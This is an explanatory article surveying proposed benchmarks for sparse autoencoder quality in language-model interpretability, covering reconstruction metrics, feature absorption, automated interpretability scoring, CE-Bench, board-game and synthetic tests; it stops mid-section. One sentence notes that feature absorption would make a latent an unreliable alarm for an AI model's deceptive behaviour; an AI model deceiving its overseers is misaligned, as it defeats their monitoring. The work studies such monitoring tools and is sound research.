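# Benchmarks for sparse autoencoder quality: the proposals, why none is settled, and who should design and run a shared one

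## What a sparse autoencoder is and why its quality is hard to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, a DNA sequence or words that begin with S. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Researchers have trained them on models ranging from one-layer toy models to GPT-4 and have proposed many new designs as improvements, but the field has no agreed way to measure whether one SAE is better than another.

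### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. SAEs most often take as input the residual stream, the vector that every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

Reading an activation vector one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in the vector. They call a concept that the model itself represents a feature. Their working assumption is that each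 feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but if the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use this room to store many more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference,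 in which one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but interference stays low when features are rare because they seldom occur together.

The toy result doesn't settle what large models do, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise when a network has as many neurons as features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that transforms every token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. This weakens the usual case for SAEs in MLP blocks. It weakens the case less in the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't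 single out individual coordinates and researchers need some other way to find meaningful directions.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an activation vector. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper behind the most widely used suite of SAE tests, write the original design like this:

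$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries. The encoder's weight matrix $W_E$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, where $m$ is usually many times larger than $d$, and $b_E$ is a list of $m$ offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $h$ is a list of $m$ nonnegative numbers. Each position in that list is a latent. The entry $h_j$ is the strength of latent $j$ on this token, and column $j$ of the decoder matrix $W_D$ is its direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset vector $b_D$ plus each active latent's direction times its strength. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

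Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction. The second term is $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks, times the sum of the entries of $h$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that count doesn't change when an entry changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. They penalize the sum instead, which is an imperfect substitute. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every entry of $h$ and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so designers usually fix each column's length at one. Even then, the penalty makes active latents weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage.

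The two most basic measures of a trained SAE are L0 and mean squared error. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at L0 values between 20 and 200, which for an SAE with 65,000 latents means that fewer than one in 300 is active on a typical token. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) divide it by the error from always guessing the mean activation, so that 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than that guess.

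Most new designs change how the encoder decides which latents may be active. Five designs recur in the benchmark literature:

- The ReLU SAE is the original, with the equations above.
- The TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied to language models, keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest, so it sets L0 directly and needs no penalty.
- The BatchTopK SAE, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies that budget to a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
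- The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and holds the latent at zero below it.
- The Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, must reconstruct the activation from the first part of its list alone, then from a longer first part, and so on up to the full list.

### The loss recovered score

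Mean squared error treats all directions alike, though the model may lean heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also test the SAE inside the model. They remove the activation vector at one layer, put the reconstruction in its place, let the model finish its computation, and check how much worse it predicts the next token. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The loss recovered score puts the result on a scale:

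$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the whole vector (zero ablation). A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it does no better than zeros.

For a model with $H_{\text{orig}} = 2.4$, $H_0 = 12.0$ and $H^* = 2.7$, the score is (2.7 − 12.0)/(2.4 − 12.0) = 9.3/9.6, or about 0.97. The SAE appears to have captured nearly everything.

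Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model does so much damage that it inflates the score's denominator and makes almost any SAE look good. A loss of 12.0 is what a model would get by assigning equal probability to some 160,000 tokens. In the same example, an SAE could raise the loss to 3.36 and still score 0.9.

Training compute gives a more informative comparison. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so even a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Then the SAE that "recovers 97%", by raising loss from 2.4 to 2.7, gives the model the same loss as one trained with about a tenth of the compute, since (2.7/2.4)²⁰ is about 10.

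Something very similar happened when Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. The SAE scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They argue that the compute figure is the more natural measure, which seems right, but calculating it requires a curve of loss against compute for the model family, which outsiders often don't have. The figure also describes only one SAE at one layer. A researcher who wants to follow a computation through several layers has to insert several SAEs, and the damage may accumulate.

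Neither figure shows what the reconstruction leaves out. In the worked example, the omitted information behind the 0.3 rise in loss, or the lost nine-tenths of the compute, could be unimportant noise or exactly the features an investigator is looking for.

### Why sparse, accurate reconstruction is not the goal

An SAE could reconstruct activations almost perfectly with very few active latents and still be useless. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point to the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1, meaning only one latent is active at a time. It could keep a separate latent for every activation vector that ever occurs and look each one up. Its reconstruction would be perfect and it would be as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing because it wouldn't break the activations into parts.

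Nobody trains that SAE, but ordinary SAEs have milder versions of the problem. One is feature splitting, in which a concept that has a single latent in a small SAE splits into several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They regard this kind of split as fairly harmless because a person can find both latents and combine them. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried. If "punctuation mark" splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the SAE no longer has a latent for the general concept, which may be what the model uses.

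Feature absorption is worse because it is hard to notice. In another SAE on the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent, number 6510, that looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. Yet it doesn't activate on the token "short", while latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", does. To test whether latent 1085 was carrying the spelling information, they used ablation, setting latents to zero and measuring how the model's ability to name the first letter changed. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed only the component of its direction aligned with "starts with S", showing that the specific latent had absorbed the general feature.

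The loss function rewards this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two features at right angles, each of strength 1, and the second never occurs without the first. An SAE with one latent per feature uses both latents on the word "short", so its penalty term is 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE that merges the two directions into its "short" latent uses only that latent, and its penalty term is √2, or about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, and they have the same loss on every other S-word. The merged SAE has lower L0 and lower loss, so training favours it, although the SAE with separate latents describes the features correctly.

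Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. Once the second feature could occur only alongside the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second feature was present. This is a problem for the whole method, because the features were sparse directions, which was all that SAEs were supposed to need. The failure comes from hierarchy, which is common in human concepts. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. SAEBench now uses their measure of absorption as one of its scores. Absorption is about the worst flaw a latent could have if someone hopes to use it as an alarm for deceptive behaviour, because the latent would silently miss arbitrary cases.

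Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE against these failures. Its early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a general latent can't omit the cases that a later, more specialized latent covers. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, their SAEs showed much less absorption but reconstructed activations slightly worse. A researcher who compared designs only by reconstruction at equal L0 would have rejected the Matryoshka SAE, even though it is the better design if absorption is what matters.

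### The missing list of features

"Starts with S" is easy to check because a token's spelling settles whether it qualifies, so Chanin and colleagues could count the tokens that a latent should have caught. But the central difficulty in measuring SAE quality is that nobody knows the true list of features that a real language model represents, which is what an SAE is supposed to recover.

It isn't even clear what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers apply afterwards. If features are only a description,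 there may be no unique set of them to recover, and a sparse autoencoder's quality would have to mean its usefulness for some purpose.

Researchers can't compute an SAE's quality directly, so in practice they use proxy metrics. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had looked for a single number to serve as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning and had found nothing satisfactory. They had tried the total information in the SAE and its data, but it didn't track whether the latents made sense to people. Instead, they read latents by hand, checked how often latents were active, measured reconstruction error, and used toy models.

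Later proxies are more systematic, but each relies on an assumption. For example, Gao and colleagues collected 61 labelled classification tasks and checked whether any single latent could do each one. The test takes little compute, but they acknowledge that it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids having to guess the features by using artificial activations built from a known list of them, though a good score is evidence about real models only insofar as the artificial activations resemble real ones.

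The choice of proxy affects which SAE designs researchers adopt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes SAE research as advancing by small comparisons. Someone changes a penalty or an activation function and reports a better score, and others build on the version that scored higher. If the scores rank SAEs badly, the field can spend years accepting changes that only look like improvements and discarding some real ones.

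## Scoring latents by whether they can be explained

Bricken and colleagues judged the latents in their SAEs by reading the texts that activated each one and deciding whether those texts had something in common. Nobody can do that for the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Automated interpretability scoring uses a language model to do the reading instead. It assumes that a latent stands for something recognisable if a short description of it is enough to predict when it activates.

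### The steps

SAEBench includes a typical version. Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 latents per SAE, picked at random from those that activate at all, and use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the exact counts. For one latent, the procedure is:

1. Run the model under study over about two million tokens of text and record where the latent activates.
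2. Choose 15 windows of 21 tokens in which it activates, most of them from its strongest activations, and mark the activating tokens.
3. Have a language model, the explainer, read the windows and write a short description of what activates the latent.
4. Give the judge this description and 14 new windows without marks. Two contain some of the latent's strongest activations, two contain other activations, and ten are random.
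5. Have the judge list the windows in which it expects the latent to activate. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

The SAE's score is the average over its latents, and it should be compared with a baseline of about 0.71. A sparse latent is inactive in nearly all random text, so a judge that answered "none" every time would get about ten windows out of 14 right without reading the description. Chanin measured an average of 0.84 for a widely used SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, which is clearly better than the baseline, but only by 0.13.

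### From simulation to detection

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to single neurons rather than SAE latents. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used that description to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on every token of a text, a step called simulation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

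They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, about one in 300, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even the good scores were weak evidence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same descriptions, one that requires a neuron to activate on every text that refers to the described concept and on no others. The descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in still had high error rates.

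Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAEs. They objected that simulation takes too much compute, and that researchers had reduced it by testing mostly on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. An SAE latent is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, so they thought it more important to predict whether it activates than how strongly. They proposed several tests that need less compute and compared them with simulation. People also rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts that activated the latents, across 700 texts in all.

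| Test | The judge's task | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Decide whether a text activates the latent anywhere | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Measure the similarity of description and text with a small model | about $50 | 0.32 |

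The first three costs are for using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge, with 100 texts per latent. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and colleagues developed the pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

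SAEBench's score is a form of detection. Based on these numbers, fuzzing would have been the better choice, since it costs nearly the same and its scores match human judgments more closely.

### A bad latent, a bad description or a bad judge

A low score may come from a poor explanation rather than a poor latent. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to food, often leftovers. When the explainer saw only the latent's strongest activations, it described that pattern, and the detection score was 0.89. When it saw a sample from the whole range of activations, it wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and possession, and the score fell to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

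Showing the explainer only strong activations doesn't always produce a better description. For another latent, the explainer then described buffers in the sense of protective barriers, which scored 0.74. The sample from the whole range showed that the latent also responds to "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader description scored 0.93.

Changing the judge can change the score about as much as changing the SAE. With the descriptions held fixed, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version as judge lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. In the same study, an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.74 and one with 16,000 scored 0.70. So scores from two papers that used different judges can't be compared. The problem is smaller within one paper, because every SAE gets the same explainer and judge, and many of the errors should average out over 1,000 latents unless one design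 produces latents that are harder to put into words.

One response is to improve the descriptions. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free English, which they find vague and inconsistent, with a structured language for describing patterns in text. Their descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. But no description of the input will adequately explain a latent whose meaning is in its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

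High scores can also mislead. Suppose a latent responds to "bank" only when the word means a financial institution, and the explainer writes "the word bank". Randomly chosen inactive texts rarely contain the word in either sense, so the judge will almost never make an error that shows the explanation is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing the inactive texts from those that activate similar latents.

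The test probably misses feature absorption for the same reason. The "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short" would get a sensible description, and the judge would seldom see a window in which "short" was the only word starting with S. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that automated scores generally rose as SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Choosing an SAE's width by its automated score would therefore tend to increase absorption.

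The score also depends only on when a latent activates, not on its decoder direction. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, which ruins the reconstruction, the score stayed the same. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report that SAEs fitted to models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs fitted to trained models.

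The score's most serious weakness for comparing SAE designs is that it often fails to tell them apart. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier work had struggled to find statistically significant differences. They cite a comparison by Anthropic's interpretability team in which most designs performed about equally, though better than the standard ReLU SAE. Chanin later had no more success distinguishing variants of the Matryoshka SAE. Most recent designs may produce latents that are equally easy to describe. If so, the score is correct but no longer useful for choosing among them, because they differ in things it doesn't measure.

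### Testing latents without descriptions

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, ICLR) scores latents without describing them. It counts a latent as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no one can say what the activating texts have in common. This removes the explainer and the choices about which examples to show it and how to prompt it.

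Their main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the texts activate the latent at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. The activating tokens are marked in those four, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

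Most of the experiments used four TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 32, on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents and found the intruder 64% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. But the choice of judge matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones.

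In a variation on the test, all five texts activated the latent, four strongly and one weakly. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak example 51% of the time when the gap in strength was largest. It could not have done so if latents simply switched on and off for a single concept. What a latent responds to therefore often changes with the strength of its activation, and a description based on its strongest activations covers only part of its behaviour.

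To score latents with less compute, Paulo and Belrose use a small embedding model (400 million parameters), which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together. A latent scores well if new activating texts lie closer to known activating texts than to inactive ones, and new inactive texts lie closer to the inactive ones. The model's scores had a correlation with human intruder detection of only 0.42 before extra training and 0.78 after it.

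On the 105 latents, intruder detection by a language model had a correlation of 0.75 with the human intruder scores, while fuzzing, an older method that needs a description, had 0.77. Removing the description made the test simpler and easier to standardise, but it didn't bring the results closer to human judgement than fuzzing did. Detection, the type of test in SAEBench, did much worse, at 0.48.

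The embedding score also correlated with fuzzing at 0.87. Some of that correlation may come from the extra training, for which Paulo and Belrose chose latents that already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection.

All these correlations concern the ranking of individual latents. Paulo and Belrose didn't test whether intruder detection can rank SAE designs, which is what a benchmark has to do. They say the field has "weak consensus about which benchmarks to use", and their paper adds two more candidates.

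### CE-Bench and its agreement with SAEBench

Gulko, Peng and Kumar remove the judge as well as the description in *CE-Bench* (*Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, 2025). They filtered 117 million WikiData entries down to about 16,000 familiar concepts and objects, then sampled 1,000 and checked them by hand. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of short stories for each subject, 5,000 in all. One story presents the subject in an extreme form, and the other is a rewrite about its opposite. For "computer", one story describes an all-powerful machine that maps global weather, and the other describes a useless device that can't add two numbers.

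To score an SAE, they run both stories through the language model and average each latent's activation over each story, which gives two lists, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Then they compute

$$\max|V_1 - V_2| + \max|V_1 + V_2 - I_{\text{avg}}| - \alpha S$$

after rescaling the latents to make them comparable. The first term, the contrastive score, is large if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. The second, the independence score, is large if some latent responds to this subject much more or less than usual, where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs. $S$ is a measure of sparsity that apparently rises with the number of active latents, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

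The result is exactly repeatable and takes little compute. Exact repeatability is only a small advantage, though, because Chanin found that the automated score varies by about half a percent when the same SAE is scored again. Each maximum picks out a single latent, so an SAE could score well with one responsive latent per story pair and thousands of meaningless ones. A high score also doesn't show that the responsive latent tracks the intended contrast, because the two stories may differ in mood or vocabulary too.

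The main evidence for CE-Bench is that it agrees with SAEBench's automated interpretability score, which is only one of SAEBench's eight measures. Gulko and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.71 across 48 SAEs. The two scores put 77% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The comparison leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, for which Gulko and colleagues had no SAEBench scores.

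The 0.71 is partly a result of tuning. Without the sparsity penalty, the correlation was 0.55. Gulko and colleagues then tried several values of $\alpha$, kept 0.25 because it gave the highest correlation, and reported that correlation on the same SAEs. They defend using the maximum over latents partly because averaging gave a correlation of 0.58. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that sparser SAEs tend to get higher automated scores, so the penalty may raise the correlation just by adding L0 to the formula. A comparison with L0 alone would show how much the stories contribute, but Gulko and colleagues don't include one.

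Even an untuned 0.71 would prove little about quality. Let $a$ be the correlation between CE-Bench and the automated score, and $b$ the correlation between the automated score and the true quality of an SAE. The correlation between CE-Bench and true quality can then be as low as

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.71$ and $b = 0.7$, this is about zero. CE-Bench could therefore be unrelated to quality even if the automated score is a fairly good measure of quality and CE-Bench agrees with it as well as reported. That is the worst case, and there is no particular reason to expect it. But tuning a benchmark to match another score also makes it more likely to share that score's errors, such as its failure to detect absorption.

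The agreement does support a more modest use, which Gulko and colleagues suggest, as a low-compute filter during development for people who would otherwise run the automated score. Any stronger use depends on $b$, which nobody knows. Chanin couldn't estimate it on synthetic activations, where the true features are known, because the explainer needs real text to describe. The closest figure is the correlation of 0.59 between detection scores and human ratings, but it covers individual descriptions rather than whole SAEs.

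## Tests where the right features are known

Language models come with no list of the right features, so some researchers test SAEs in settings where they can write one beforehand and count how many of its features an SAE finds. But the more complete the list, the less the activations resemble those of a working language model.

### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models, one trained on transcripts of 16 million human chess games and the other on transcripts of 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The transcripts list only the moves, not the board. Even so, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, can recover the position of the pieces from the model's activations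 almost perfectly. So the model represents the board, and anyone can work out the state of the board from the moves.

The answer key is a list of yes-or-no properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which makes 768 properties, and Othello has 128. The first score, coverage, looks for the latent that best detects each property:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

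Here $G$ is the list of properties, and $\phi_{i,t}$ counts latent $i$ as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. A coverage of 1 means every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the latents together recover the state of the board. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues identified every latent whose activation correctly indicates some property of the board at least 95% of the time. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any latent for that property was active, then calculated the F1 score of the predicted board.

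| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top and bottom rows give the scores a floor and a ceiling. The SAEs score far above the floor, whereas automated interpretability scores are often not much higher for a trained model than for one with random weights. But the chess SAE has a coverage of only 0.48, even though its reconstruction score is 0.85. Probably many of its latents respond to a piece only in certain positions, so each one misses most cases but together they catch nearly all of them. Someone looking for a single latent that detects a knight on f3 would often not find one.

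The new scores also distinguished between SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents, which did equally well on L0 and loss recovered. The wider SAEs had better coverage and reconstruction. Some of that gain may arise only because coverage picks the best latent from twice as many. Picking the best of thousands can produce a fair amount of coverage by itself, as the 0.27 for an untrained Othello model shows.

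These tests give an SAE no credit for finding a concept that the model uses but the researchers left off the list. Results from game models may also not apply to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model's features are far denser than a language model's, with an L0 close to 128 in some late layers of a model whose activation vectors have 128 entries. An SAE design could therefore do well on Othello and badly on text, where few features are active at once. Karvonen's later benchmark, SAEBench, uses ordinary language models, and the board-game tests are now mostly of historical interest.

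### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a real language model, GPT-2 Small, on a narrow task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out which parts of GPT-2 do this and what information they pass on. The three attributes that matter are the name of the indirect object (Mary), the name of the subject (John), and which of the two comes first.

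Makelov, Lange and Nanda built the ideal features by averaging. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then roughly

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average and each $u$ is one of these features. To change Mary to Mike, they subtract the Mary vector and add the Mike vector, and the model behaves roughly as though the prompt had begun "When Mike and John". For the object name and the order of the names, such edits led to the same next word as activations from a real Mike prompt more than 80% of the time. The features may not be exactly the ones GPT-2 uses, but they are good enough to compare an SAE with.

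The comparison has three parts:

- **Reconstruction.** Does the model still do the task when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, and does it fail when they are taken out?
- **Control.** How well can a few latents change one attribute? An algorithm picks latents to remove from the original activation and latents to add from the Mike prompt, without regard to what anyone thinks the latents mean.
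- **Interpretation.** Do individual latents match attributes, or simple combinations of them, with a high F1 score?

The control test is the cleverest of these, because an SAE can pass it with features other than the ones the researchers chose.

In the May 2024 version, SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised features. Edits using SAEs trained only on prompts of this kind could change the order and, to a small extent, the object name. SAEs trained on general text often needed edits to 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and did about as well as SAEs trained on the task prompts with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values.

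Much of that verdict turned out to reflect how the SAEs were trained. Makelov then searched more carefully for good SAEs and reported in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024) that they nearly matched the supervised features while exchanging only two latents per edit. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, beat the original ReLU design. TopK SAEs did better still in most cases, even with k fixed at 3 to match the three attributes. The 2025 conference version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* accordingly describes the newer designs as competitive with supervised features. A benchmark result for SAEs in general can therefore reverse within months because someone tuned them better.

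The revised result is narrow, though. Makelov chose the ReLU and gated SAEs partly by how close their edits came to the target activations, which is nearly the test itself. He also trained all of them on 20,000 prompts of this one kind, with 2,000 passes over the data. SAEs can therefore find these features when trained only on such prompts, but a researcher who downloads an SAE trained on general text can't assume it contains them.

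Testing against known features also revealed a failure that reconstruction error would not have shown. In one part of the circuit, the activations carry both the subject name and the object name, and the model uses both, but the object names have slightly larger vectors. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned many latents for object names and very few for subject names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion and reproduced it in toy models.

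This is the most convincing of the three approaches where it applies, because it uses a real network and tests something people want to do with SAEs. But researchers must already understand how the network performs the task, and they must choose the right attributes, which Makelov and colleagues describe as a crucial modelling decision. They would have to repeat that work for each new task.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

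Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do without a language model in *SynthSAEBench*. They generate artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. One activation takes four steps:

1. **Choose the active features.** Each feature has its own base rate, from 40% of activations for the most common to one in 2,000 for the rarest. The generator draws a random number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold set by its rate. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
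2. **Give each one a strength.** Strengths come from a normal distribution, with an average of 5 for the most common feature and 4 for the rarest. Negative values become zero.
3. **Apply the family trees.** Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which every parent has four children and there are three generations below the root (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree). A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. "Poodle" requires "dog" and rules out "husky". A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger.
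4. **Add everything up.** The activation is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ (usually zero), $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a fixed offset. About 34 features are active on average.

The directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them apart. Some interference remains, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction).

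An SAE trains only on the activations, not on the directions or strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs on real models to have fewer latents than features too. Training on 200 million activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Chanin estimates in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) that properly testing one design change on language-model SAEs can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

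### Matching latents to features

The benchmark has two main measures of quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE learned the right directions:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. All the directions have length one, so $|w_j \cdot d_i|$ is the absolute value of the cosine similarity. The matching pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total is as high as possible.

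Take an invented case with three features and three latents, and these cosine similarities:

| | "animal" | "dog" | "number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Latent B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Latents A and B are both closest to "animal", but only one can be matched to it. The total is highest when B is matched to "animal", A to "dog" and C to "number", which gives an MCC of (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8. If latents could share a feature, the average would be 0.87, even though no latent closely matches "dog".

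The F1 score measures whether latents are active at the right times. For this score, each latent goes with the feature closest to its direction, and sharing is allowed. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

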